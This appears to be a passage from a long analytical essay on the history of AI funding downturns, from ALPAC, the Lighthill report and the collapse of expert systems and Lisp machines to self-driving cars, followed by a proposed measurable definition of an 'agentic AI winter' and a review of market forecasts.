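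ALPAC recommended spending on tools for human translators. It also wanted the government to fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Officials at the Academy feared readers would take the report as a reason to stop funding linguistics too, so they attached a statement in which Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it at four or five centres.

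### Where the translation money went

Some sponsors had begun to withdraw before ALPAC reported. Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, wrote that agencies had grown pessimistic and reduced their funding over the previous four or five years. ALPAC's list of grants supports this for some agencies but not others. The Air Force's spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year the Air Force's translation system came into full use, then fell to $680,000. The CIA gave Georgetown more than $430,000 in both 1960 and 1961, but Georgetown received nothing after 1963. The NSF's grants, added up by date, rose from about $0.6 million in 1959 to $1.5 million in 1964. Some of that money supported general linguistics, so the NSF may already have been moving towards the kind of research ALPAC would recommend.

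After the ALPAC report, American government funding for machine translation largely disappeared for about twenty years. ALPAC put total spending up to then at almost $20 million, while Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, because the larger figure includes computer equipment, foreign research and the cost of ALPAC itself. He also notes that the decline was gradual. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had closed before 1966, while Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

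Machine translation still had a few satisfied users. Nelson found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly read unedited machine translations, which cost no less than human translations there but arrived much sooner. In 1967, the director of the Georgetown project predicted that freely usable machine translation was at most five years away, but admitted that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the field.

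### Lighthill's report on British AI

In Britain, a public body called the Science Research Council decided most grants for university science. It was receiving more applications for AI research, and its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it the next year, with replies by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

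Haigh gives a less neutral account, in which the Council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer. If Haigh is right, officials had already lost confidence in the laboratory, and Lighthill gave them a public reason to cut its funding.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

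- **A, advanced automation:** machines that do a practical job, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that biologists and psychologists can test against data from people and animals.
- **B, building robots:** machines that imitate human abilities without doing useful work. Lighthill also called this the "bridge", because its supporters justified it by what it could contribute to A and C.

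He approved of A and C, although he thought both had often fallen short of expectations. He considered progress in B even worse and doubted there was a good reason to fund it. He argued that without B, AI was not a single field, because A belonged with engineering and computer science, and C with biology and psychology.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Many programs of the time solved problems by searching through sequences of moves. If each step has *b* choices and the solution takes *d* steps, a full search has to examine up to *b*ᵈ sequences. With ten choices per step, that is 100,000 sequences for five steps and 10 billion for ten. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need a tenth of a second for five steps, nearly three hours for ten, and about 32 years for 15. A machine a thousand times faster could search only three steps further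 in the same time.

A program could therefore do well on a small demonstration and be useless on a realistic problem. The claim that early agent gains came from easy fixes is similar, but it is about simple mistakes that developers have since corrected, whereas Lighthill was concerned with test problems that were too small.

The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which choices the program can ignore. If a heuristic reduces ten choices to three at each step, a ten-step search shrinks from 10 billion sequences to about 59,000. Lighthill complained that good heuristics came from people who had put detailed knowledge of one subject into the program. The program did not learn that knowledge itself, and a rule for chess did not help with chemistry.

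### The replies and the British cuts

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland wrote the longest published reply, which discussed what AI had contributed to psychology. Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Michie added shorter comments. Lighthill debated Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, in a BBC television programme.

McCarthy argues in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main purpose, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead, whatever plays it. If that study is a science in its own right, it can be justified without being useful to engineers or biologists.

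McCarthy also objects that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it, though this does not answer the charge that they had failed to solve it. He concedes that some had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics. He also criticises colleagues who wrote programs that did something new but never explained how they worked, and calls AI only moderately successful so far. He and Lighthill disagreed largely about the field's purpose and how much time it deserved.

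The Council's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Michie's laboratory had the most to lose, because robotics and language processing were the areas Lighthill had criticised most. Research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, so the histories that describe the complete dismantling of British AI exaggerate. The next major programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of Alvey, a government computing initiative that began the following year.

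### DARPA's new rules and its disappointments

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) was the largest sponsor of AI. In the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Its computing office chose researchers it trusted and let them decide what to study, without requiring competitive review or promises of specific results.

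Congress ended this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many legislators thought the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required defence research to serve a military purpose, although Haigh gives 1973 as the date of the law that restricted ARPA. The agency moved its money to projects with definite goals, such as autonomous tanks and battle management systems, while the NSF took on more of the country's basic research. By 1974, AI researchers had trouble finding money for open-ended work.

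DARPA's staff were also disappointed with what some researchers had delivered. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that his colleagues had promised too much in one proposal and felt obliged to promise even more in the next. He said people at DARPA talked of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting their contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing.

DARPA's speech-understanding programme was the clearest disappointment. It began in 1971 as a five-year effort to recognise speech from a limited vocabulary in nearly real time, and DARPA hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy came closest to the official goals, but largely because its builders had put information about the possible sentences into the program. Speakers had to keep to those sentences, so the system was of little use to a pilot.

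DARPA probably let its speech programme run for the planned five years and then chose not to continue it. Carnegie Mellon and two other groups gave demonstrations in 1976, at the end of that period, which is hard to reconcile with the common account that DARPA cancelled Carnegie Mellon's $3 million-a-year contract in 1974. Companies later built successful speech products with techniques from Carnegie Mellon's work.

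The new rules and the poor results should have had different effects. A rule against undirected research would take money from good and bad projects alike, in every field the military supported, but would leave room for AI with a military use. Disappointment with results would take money from groups that had failed to deliver, even if their work was military. The move to tanks and battle management fits the effect of the rules, while the end of the speech programme, which had a military purpose from the start, fits the effect of disappointment. Both therefore played a part, but the general shortage of money by 1974 was probably due more to the rules, because it also affected researchers who had not failed at anything.

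### Haigh's objection

Haigh's main evidence that AI kept growing is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the decade.

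These figures are good evidence that interest did not collapse, but weaker evidence about funding. Joining a society costs little, many of SIGART's members worked mainly in other fields, and a book that mentions AI may be attacking it. A laboratory could lose a $2 million contract while hundreds of students and programmers elsewhere joined the society.

Haigh thinks the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that researchers from those laboratories later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs that shaped the field's history. He also doubts that Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory caused funding to fall in other countries, since American support for science was changing anyway.

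If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall across the field, the 1970s were not one. But the cuts were severe for American machine translation, much of British AI and the laboratories that had depended on ARPA's open-ended grants.

### The order of events

| Research | First trouble | Decision or report | Loss of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | By 1962, Georgetown's output still needs human editing after eight years' work | ALPAC, 1966 | Georgetown in 1963; last two projects in 1972 and 1975 |
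| Open-ended AI research at ARPA | No single technical failure | Law of 1969, or 1973 by Haigh's date | Money scarce by 1974 |
| British AI | Combinatorial explosion, known from the field's early years | Lighthill, 1973 | After 1973, for almost a decade |
| US speech understanding | Systems accept only a restricted set of sentences | No renewal after the planned five years | About 1976 |

The delay between technical disappointment and funding cuts varied widely. Georgetown lost its funding about a year after its system turned out to need human editors. For machine translation as a whole, four years passed before ALPAC reported, and the last projects survived up to nine years after that. In Britain, researchers worked for well over a decade with a problem they all knew about before the Council cut their funding.

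Part of the delay was administrative, since an agency that stops approving new grants usually keeps paying existing ones. Sponsors also had different aims. The CIA wanted translations it could use and stopped funding Georgetown in 1963, while the NSF supported research for its own sake and was still increasing its grants in 1964.

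## The collapse of expert systems and Lisp machines, 1984 to 1993

Researchers first discussed an "AI winter" in public in 1984, on a panel titled "The Dark Ages of AI" at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference in Austin, Texas. The field was booming at the time. Start-ups were selling AI software, large companies were setting up AI groups, governments were spending heavily again, and the conference had begun to resemble a trade show.

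Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than a few years and thought people now expected too much. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the printed transcript, includes his worst case for five years later. In this scenario, the US military's new AI programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles don't work. Japan's programme goes nowhere and its government abandons computing. Every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was likely.

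The transcript does not contain the chain reaction that popular histories often say the panel predicted, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Roger Schank of Yale, the panellist usually credited with the prediction, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about big companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed the companies, their presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and research would lose its money.

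Other panellists were more hopeful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a "shakeout" among companies but thought government funding would probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University thought disappointed customers would learn what AI could do and adjust their expectations rather than abandon it. He had designed XCON, the most famous AI product of the time. When someone in the audience asked for other successes, he could name several systems but didn't know how much money most of them saved.

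### How an expert system worked

XCON was an expert system, a program that makes a specialist's decisions by applying rules collected from specialists. A simplified rule for putting together a computer order might read:

IF the order includes a disk drive AND no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add a cabinet.

A second program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of the order. When a rule's conditions are true, the engine carries out the instruction, adds the result to the facts and checks the rules again. The new cabinet, for example, might trigger a rule about power supplies. The process continues until no rule applies.

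"Knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the rules that had led to it and asked the experts what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led much of the early work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

XCON seemed to prove him right. It turned customers' requirements for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) VAX computers into complete parts lists for the factory. The first version had 480 rules, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. XCON replaced a long process of review and testing, and accounts of the time credited it with cutting months from delivery. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, although some histories give $40 million as the six-year total.

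The task suited rules unusually well. DEC had designed most of the parts, so its engineers knew how they fitted together. The same decisions came up in many orders, so writing one rule could save work many times.

### Why more rules brought smaller gains

Knowledge engineers began with the common cases. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a year, and each batch of 100 rules handles half of the orders that the earlier rules got wrong. The first batch handles 5,000 orders, the second 2,500 and the fifth only about 310. If every rule costs the same to write, the fifth batch costs 16 times as much per order as the first.

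Rules can also interfere with each other. A set of 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs, and a set ten times as large has about 11.5 million. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find the ones that do. At the Austin panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that a faster machine with 30,000 rules would solve the remaining problems.

An expert system could fail badly in cases its authors had not foreseen, a weakness researchers called brittleness. Any new product could make correct rules wrong. If DEC introduced a disk drive twice as wide as the old ones, the cabinet rule would still accept a single free slot. A technician would see that the drive didn't fit, but the program didn't account for width unless someone had written a rule about it.

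By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million, which DEC could easily afford if its claimed savings were real. A company with the same staff and a tenth of the savings would have lost money. Systems meant to replace experts also required customers to hire specialists, who were scarce and expensive. Haigh concludes that the software market failed because most customers could not develop the skills to use what they had bought.

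He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, became impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Customers were evidently willing to buy ambitious software from young companies, so a general loss of interest in new technology can't explain the decline of expert systems.

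Doug Lenat tried to fix brittleness by giving a program the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that his project, Cyc, would need about 2,000 person-years to encode an encyclopedia's worth of facts. After that, it was supposed to learn by reading. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the period, reports that the project was expected to take ten years when it began in 1984. In 1989 the estimate was five more years, and in 1999 it was about another ten to reach a consumer product. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules without achieving Lenat's original aim.

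### How far agents resemble expert systems

Expert systems are the closest historical parallel to the argument that agents have used up their easy gains. In both cases, early fixes dealt with the common failures and left rarer or harder ones. Phillips found that companies built many prototypes of expert systems that never went into production, much like the agent pilots that stalled in 2025. The employees who now check agents' work are also roughly equivalent to DEC's maintenance staff.

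The parallel is weaker in how developers improve their systems. A rule about cabinets could correct only the decisions it described, and 500 more rules about computers did nothing for a system that diagnosed infections. Training a language model can make it better at recovering from errors in many tasks at once, including some that nobody wrote a rule for. Expert systems had no counterpart to the steady growth of METR's time horizon over several generations of models. A customer can also get a better agent by switching to a new model, while DEC had to keep rewriting its own rules.

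This difference would shrink if Patel is right that companies will have to train agents separately for each small workplace skill. Building thousands of RL environments would then look a lot like knowledge engineering, with the cost rising as the tasks became rarer. With expert systems, an engineer could at least trace a mistake to a particular rule and change it, which nobody can do reliably with a language model.

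### The Lisp machine market

Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers built for the programming language Lisp. American AI researchers preferred Lisp because it handles words, lists and other symbols easily. But Lisp programs needed a lot of memory, and in the early 1970s researchers usually had to share one large computer. Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and a colleague at MIT built a machine that ran Lisp efficiently for a single user. In 1980, people from MIT's AI laboratory helped start two companies to sell such machines, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI).

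Symbolics grew quickly at first. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in May that it had 880 employees and that its half-year revenue had risen 73% to $51.6 million. Phillips puts the Lisp machine market at $200 million in 1986, of which Symbolics had 58% and LMI 13%. Texas Instruments and Xerox had most of the rest.

Lisp machines had an advantage only while ordinary computers ran Lisp poorly. If a specialised machine is four times as fast as a general one, and the general one doubles in speed every 18 months, the advantage disappears in three years unless the specialised machine improves too. Makers of general workstations sold to engineers, banks and universities as well as AI groups, so they could spread the cost of designing new chips over far more customers. A Symbolics machine was still much better for writing Lisp than one from Sun Microsystems, but it cost about twice as much.

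Prices fell sharply as a result. A Symbolics machine cost $140,000 in the early 1980s and $40,000 in 1987, so the company had to sell three and a half times as many for the same revenue. By then, almost everyone who wanted a machine already had one. In July 1987 Sun announced its own AI programming tools for general-purpose workstations at $3,500, according to Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Workstations* (1987).

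LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, three months before that announcement, so Sun's new tools cannot have caused its failure. It had not made a profit since 1980, and it was losing customers to Symbolics and to Texas Instruments, which could afford to sell Lisp machines at a loss. Symbolics survived longer, but its product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988, and it cut its staff to 450. When it went bankrupt in January 1993, it was still paying for ten-year leases it had signed in 1986 on offices it turned out not to need.

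The Lisp software still worked. By 1999 the Symbolics programming environment ran on an ordinary DEC computer at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips, using a program that imitated the old hardware. Withington, in *The Lisp Machine*, blames the machines' decline on the failure of the vendors, the move to standard computers and the arrival of faster, simpler processors. He worked for Symbolics, so he had a reason to emphasise the hardware, but Phillips also describes a good product that general-purpose computers undercut.

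Cheaper hardware can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped the companies that sold expert systems. Some moved their products to cheaper computers, but few found enough buyers. Palladian Software raised more than $20 million and sold a financial adviser program for $95,000 a copy. Its revenue was only an estimated $1 million to $2 million a year when its founder resigned in 1987, and it closed in 1989. Another Palladian product, for planning factory work, cost $136,000 in 1987. By 1990 a different company was selling a personal computer version for $4,000.

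A company could also lose its market for reasons unrelated to AI. Applied Expert Systems made a working program for financial planners, and its main customer was the insurer Travelers. When new tax laws ended the tax shelters that Travelers sold, it dropped the business, and the software company's annual revenue fell from more than $8 million to about $2 million.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

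Fear of Japanese competition had helped start the government spending. In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate languages, with a planned budget of about $850 million. Feigenbaum warned in a popular 1983 book that Japan might overtake the United States in computing, and called for a national programme like the space shuttle. He had co-founded AI companies that would benefit from such a programme.

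DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. It told Congress that the work would have direct military uses, and one of the main tests was a self-driving military vehicle. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready once computers became faster, much like the belief Chandrasekaran criticised. By 1985 it had spent about $100 million on 92 projects.

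Speech recognition went well, but several other projects disappointed, and the federal government was cutting budgets. Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply in 1987. The agency abandoned the vehicle at the end of that year and moved its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work. Disappointing results, tight budgets and new priorities are enough to explain the decision, without the complaints from company presidents that Schank had feared.

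The programme still produced useful work. One planning system reportedly saved the military so much during the Gulf War of 1991 that it repaid DARPA's whole investment in AI. DARPA had also funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon that became a basis for later self-driving cars.

Japan's project ran until 1992 without reaching its main goals. Phillips reports that later writers blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of running a new kind of laboratory in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. American companies had treated the project as a serious threat, but Japan never came close to dominating AI.

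### How the worst case compared with events

Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s McDermott's worst case was happening "just as described". It was right about the direction of nearly every change, but too extreme in several places:

| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as vehicles fail | DARPA dropped its vehicle in 1987 and cut other AI work, but speech research did well |
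| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan at once leaves computing | The project missed its main goals but ran until 1992 |
| Every start-up fails | LMI and Palladian failed by 1989 and Symbolics in 1993, but others survived |
| All large companies lose interest | Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989 and Texas Instruments ended its own in 1991, while DEC kept 59 people on expert systems |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to get, but university courses and most professors remained |
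| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Ohlander was right about the shakeout among companies but wrong about government funding. John McDermott was right that DEC would tolerate imperfect systems, though many other customers didn't tolerate them.

The press seems to have turned pessimistic only after the losses began. *Business Week* was still writing about the cash flowing into AI in 1985, and by Phillips's account newspapers and magazines were declaring an "AI Winter" only towards the end of the decade, when many companies were already in trouble. Researchers had been uneasy since at least 1984, which fits the first step of the popular chain, but the press does not seem to have passed their pessimism on to the people who paid for AI.

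### How deep and long the winter was

The downturn in AI research lasted much longer than the collapse of the companies. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the expert-systems boom filled AAAI's conferences and brought it substantial income. About 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors came in 1986, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Haigh finds in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that total attendance at AI conferences peaked that year, dropped sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

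Attendance is a better measure of lost commercial interest than of lost research, because many of the visitors in 1986 had come to buy or sell. Mentions of AI in English-language texts similarly peaked in the late 1980s, and by 2010 they were less than a third as common and still falling. Mentions of "expert systems" fell faster. The Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, went to two AI researchers in 1994 and to no other AI researchers until 2011.

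Both funding for AI and interest in it fell in the late 1980s, whereas membership of the main AI society had grown throughout the funding cuts of the 1970s. Haigh therefore calls this later downturn the real AI winter. The decline was not worldwide, as AI funding and the number of publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The decline in mentions also exaggerates how much work stopped, because people no longer called a program AI once it worked. Phillips took her title from a remark to that effect. Companies had begun to avoid the term before the collapse. In 1984 a member of the Austin audience from one of America's 50 largest companies said that his AI group was trying to drop "AI" and say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems".

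### What survived under other names

In the 1990s, software companies sold automated rules as "business logic", and rules also became central to network security. Some of LMI's staff founded Gensym in 1986 to build expert systems for controlling industrial processes. By 1999, Gensym had more than 250 employees and $35 million in annual revenue. It described its business as "intelligent operations management".

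Other successful work had never depended on expert systems. IBM's speech researchers replaced handwritten language rules with statistics from large collections of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed for an antitrust case. IBM did not call this AI. By the end of the 1990s, programs built on similar methods could take dictation on a home computer.

Neural networks, which AI textbooks of the early 1980s had dismissed or ignored, developed mostly outside the main AI laboratories. Neural network researchers started their own conference in 1987, the year LMI went bankrupt. In 1996 the company NCR put a neural network from Bell Labs into machines that read handwritten cheques. Researchers usually called such work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", partly because the winter had given "AI" a bad name and partly because AI groups had shown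 little interest in the work. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won a major image-recognition competition, and investors began to return.

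## What the cases share, and what an agentic AI winter would look like

Each of the earlier downturns began with success on favourable problems. Sponsors or customers then paid for work on harder ones, and most withdrew when progress proved slow or expensive. Self-driving cars are a more recent case, and the closest example of a freeze in one application while the rest of AI kept growing.

| Case | Early gain | What ran out | Who paid | What triggered the cut | What survived |
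|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Demonstration on 49 chosen sentences | Gains on unprepared text | Defense Department, CIA, NSF | Disappointed agencies, then ALPAC | Computational linguistics |
| British robotics and language research | Programs that solved small test problems | Search methods that coped with larger problems | Science Research Council | Lighthill's report | Groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex |
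| Expert systems | Rules for the commonest cases | Rules that repaid the cost of writing them | Large companies, DARPA | Weak returns, DARPA's cuts | Rules in business software |
| Lisp machines | Fast Lisp for a single user | Their speed advantage | AI groups in companies and universities | Cheaper general-purpose computers | The Lisp software |
| Self-driving cars | Smooth test drives in ordinary conditions | Fixes that each removed many failures | Carmakers, technology companies | Distant profits at Argo AI, an accident at Cruise | Waymo, driver assistance |
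| AI agents | Fixes for simple faults, then RL | Cheap increases in RL, perhaps easy fixes | Customers, investors, cloud companies | None by early December 2026 | Not applicable |

Fortune (2025) names two usual triggers of an AI winter, research that exposes a technique's limits and the failure of real-world adoption, and adds that most often both were present. Lighthill's report is an example of the first and expert systems of the second. Lisp machines fit neither well, since they worked but lost to cheaper computers. ARPA's open-ended grants don't fit the pattern either, because Congress ended them for reasons that had little to do with results.

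### Private money, revenue and shared chips

In the 1960s and 1970s, one committee or agency could end much of the support for a line of research. Agents depend on many customers, investors and cloud companies, so no single report could do the same damage. But the money is concentrated. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), citing the data firm CB Insights, reports that OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Together that is about a third of all venture capital invested worldwide.

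Private funders can also change course faster. The last American machine-translation projects lasted nine years after the ALPAC report, while a cloud company can revise its spending plan every quarter. *Another AI winter*, an essay written around the time of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, predicts that future booms and busts will be shorter than past ones because industry gets feedback sooner than universities do. Some owners are patient, however. *AI Winter Sets In* says that some observers feared an industry-wide loss of confidence after Alphabet reported that its AI subsidiary DeepMind had cost it $570 million, but Alphabet continued to fund DeepMind.

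The largest difference is revenue. Palladian, the maker of financial expert systems, earned perhaps $2 million a year, while Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in a single quarter. In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) argues that earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, whereas today's would remain valuable even if they never improved again. He expects an "AI autumn" at worst. His argument applies better to the technology than to the companies, since XCON kept working at DEC while start-ups that sold similar software closed. But customers who pay for an existing model can keep it running even if nobody funds the next one.

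Agents also share their models and chips with the rest of AI. A chip that runs a coding agent can run a chatbot an hour later, whereas a Lisp machine was of little use to anyone who didn't want Lisp. A model trained for several products may also get better at agentic work, even if agents alone wouldn't justify the cost of training it. A slump confined to agents might therefore slow their development without stopping it. Sharing also exposes agents to trouble elsewhere, because a company that can't borrow to build data centres has fewer chips for every product.

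### Self-driving cars and the cost of another nine

In 2004, no vehicle in DARPA's driverless race across the Mojave Desert got further than about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google began a driverless car project in 2009, and within a few years its test cars were giving passengers smooth rides on public roads.

Rare events then held the cars back. Suppose a thousand kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, each occur once in a million miles. A car meets one of them every thousand miles on average, but fixing one kind removes only a thousandth of these failures. *The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay from spring 2023, describes driving as many subtasks, nearly all of which a car must perform reliably. A few are far harder than the rest, so the technology can seem almost ready for years.

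Some investors stopped waiting for self-driving cars to become profitable. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022, and Ford said that profitable, fully self-driving cars were still a long way off. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

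Alphabet kept funding Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. The freeze ended some companies but did not end self-driving cars. *The prospect of an AI winter* had already argued that self-driving cars were not in a winter, citing more than $12 billion of investment in 2021 and rising patent numbers. Those investment figures predate the closures, so Waymo's growth is better evidence for that view.

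Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance AI team for five years, compared agents with self-driving cars in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability, he said, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about the same work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his time there. The stakes are lower for many agents, because a programmer can reject a bad patch before it does harm. Karpathy thinks the stakes are still high in production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

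His rule is compatible with exponential improvement, because the failure rate falls tenfold at regular intervals if every nine takes equal time. With Ord's constant failure rate, doubling an agent's horizon roughly halves its failures on short tasks, so a tenfold cut takes about 3.3 doublings. That is about 13 months per nine if the horizon doubles every four months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven. The 80% results on OpenAI's own research tasks suggest a much slower pace of about five years per nine, though that estimate comes from extending a line through two points.

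Steady progress can still disappoint investors who expected the last nines of reliability to come as quickly as the first. Argo shut down after six years. A company that has promised customers dependable agents in two years could run out of money before it delivers them, even if its agents improve steadily.

### A definition that could be checked

An agentic AI winter could mean at least a year in which customer spending on agents and investment in them are both far below their earlier peaks. Capability and research activity would not have to fall, but they would help establish the winter's cause and depth.

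| Condition | What to count | Threshold | Duration | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Customers' spending on agents | At least 30% below the best earlier quarter | Four quarters in a row | Yes |
| Funding | New money, from shares and debt, for companies that build agents or their models | At least 50% below the highest earlier four-quarter total | Four quarters | Yes |
| Capability | Longest 80% time horizon on two independent sets of tasks | Growth of less than 25% | One year | No |
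| Research activity | New papers on agents and attendance at the main AI conferences | At least 25% below the earlier peak | Two years in a row | No |

These thresholds are a new proposal, not an established standard, and nearby values would be just as defensible. The requirement that demand and funding both fall matters more than the exact numbers, because either can fall without the other. A recession could halve investment while customers used agents as much as ever, and a price war could cut customers' spending while investors remained eager.

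Revenue has grown so fast that annual totals can hide a fall in demand, so demand needs to be compared quarter by quarter. Suppose a company earns $5 billion, $12 billion, $17 billion and $25 billion in successive quarters, for a total of $59 billion. If revenue then drops to $15 billion a quarter, 40% below the peak, and stays there for a year, that year's total is still higher, at $60 billion.

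Investment is too uneven for quarterly comparisons to be reliable. According to CB Insights, AI companies raised $495.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but only $103.3 billion in the third quarter, 47% less than the average of the previous two quarters. OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised huge sums earlier in the year, account for the whole fall. Without those two, and assuming that Anthropic raised nothing in the third quarter, funding rose from an average of about $88 billion a quarter in the first half to $93 billion in the third quarter.

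Those two companies supplied 46% of the nine-month total, so if neither raised money privately for a year, that alone could nearly meet the 50% threshold. The funding condition therefore includes debt and shares sold to the public, as Anthropic's were in November.

The capability condition uses the 80% horizon because METR's 50% estimates become unreliable above 16 hours. Growth below 25% a year corresponds to a doubling time of more than three years. The condition is optional because buyers can abandon a product that still works, as they did with Lisp machines.

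Research activity is optional because it lags so much. After the expert-systems boom, conference attendance did not reach its lowest point until about 1999. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) also warns that online and hybrid meetings distort the numbers, and attributes one large conference's 2021 spike to its being held online. Counting papers as well would reduce this problem.

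The definition is hard to apply mainly because AI companies don't report spending on agents separately. Suppose agents bring in 40% of a company's revenue. If agent revenue falls by 30% and the rest grows by 20%, total revenue does not change (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1). A winter in agents could therefore go unnoticed until companies published the two figures separately.

### How earlier tests turned out

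Forecasters have tried several ways to turn a winter or a crash into a question with a definite answer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2018) asked users to predict the value of an "AI winter index" at the end of 2021. The community forecast was −0.632, and the question resolved at −0.5. A single number is easy to score, but it does not show whether customers, investors or researchers had changed their behaviour.

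Two members of the forum LessWrong bet on revenue instead. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one of them stood to win $25,000 if the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia met at least two of three conditions for a crash by the end of 2026, and to lose $5,000 otherwise. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the bet's thresholds for the whole year, and the other member asked for payment. The member who bet on a crash thought it would most plausibly come from investors while subscriptions held up, so a test based on revenue would have missed the crash he expected.

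Other tests use share prices. *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, required a fund that holds seven large technology companies to fall 35% within ten trading days. It resolved "no" for the end of 2025 and for March 2026. One trader objected that the Nasdaq's collapse after 2000 was spread over a long period, and that a fund could lose half its value a little too slowly to count. The fall in autumn 2026 was probably too slow, since the Nasdaq-100 took about seven weeks to drop 20%.

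Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* allows more time. It requires either that three AI companies' shares stay down at least 30% for three months, or that venture funding and valuations are lower for two quarters. At least three major news outlets must also call the event an AI crash or the equivalent. Some shares had fallen far enough by the end of 2026. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), an opinion column, says the average company devoted purely to AI was down 53%. But venture funding could satisfy the second option by dipping for two quarters after a record, even if it was still double the level of a year earlier.

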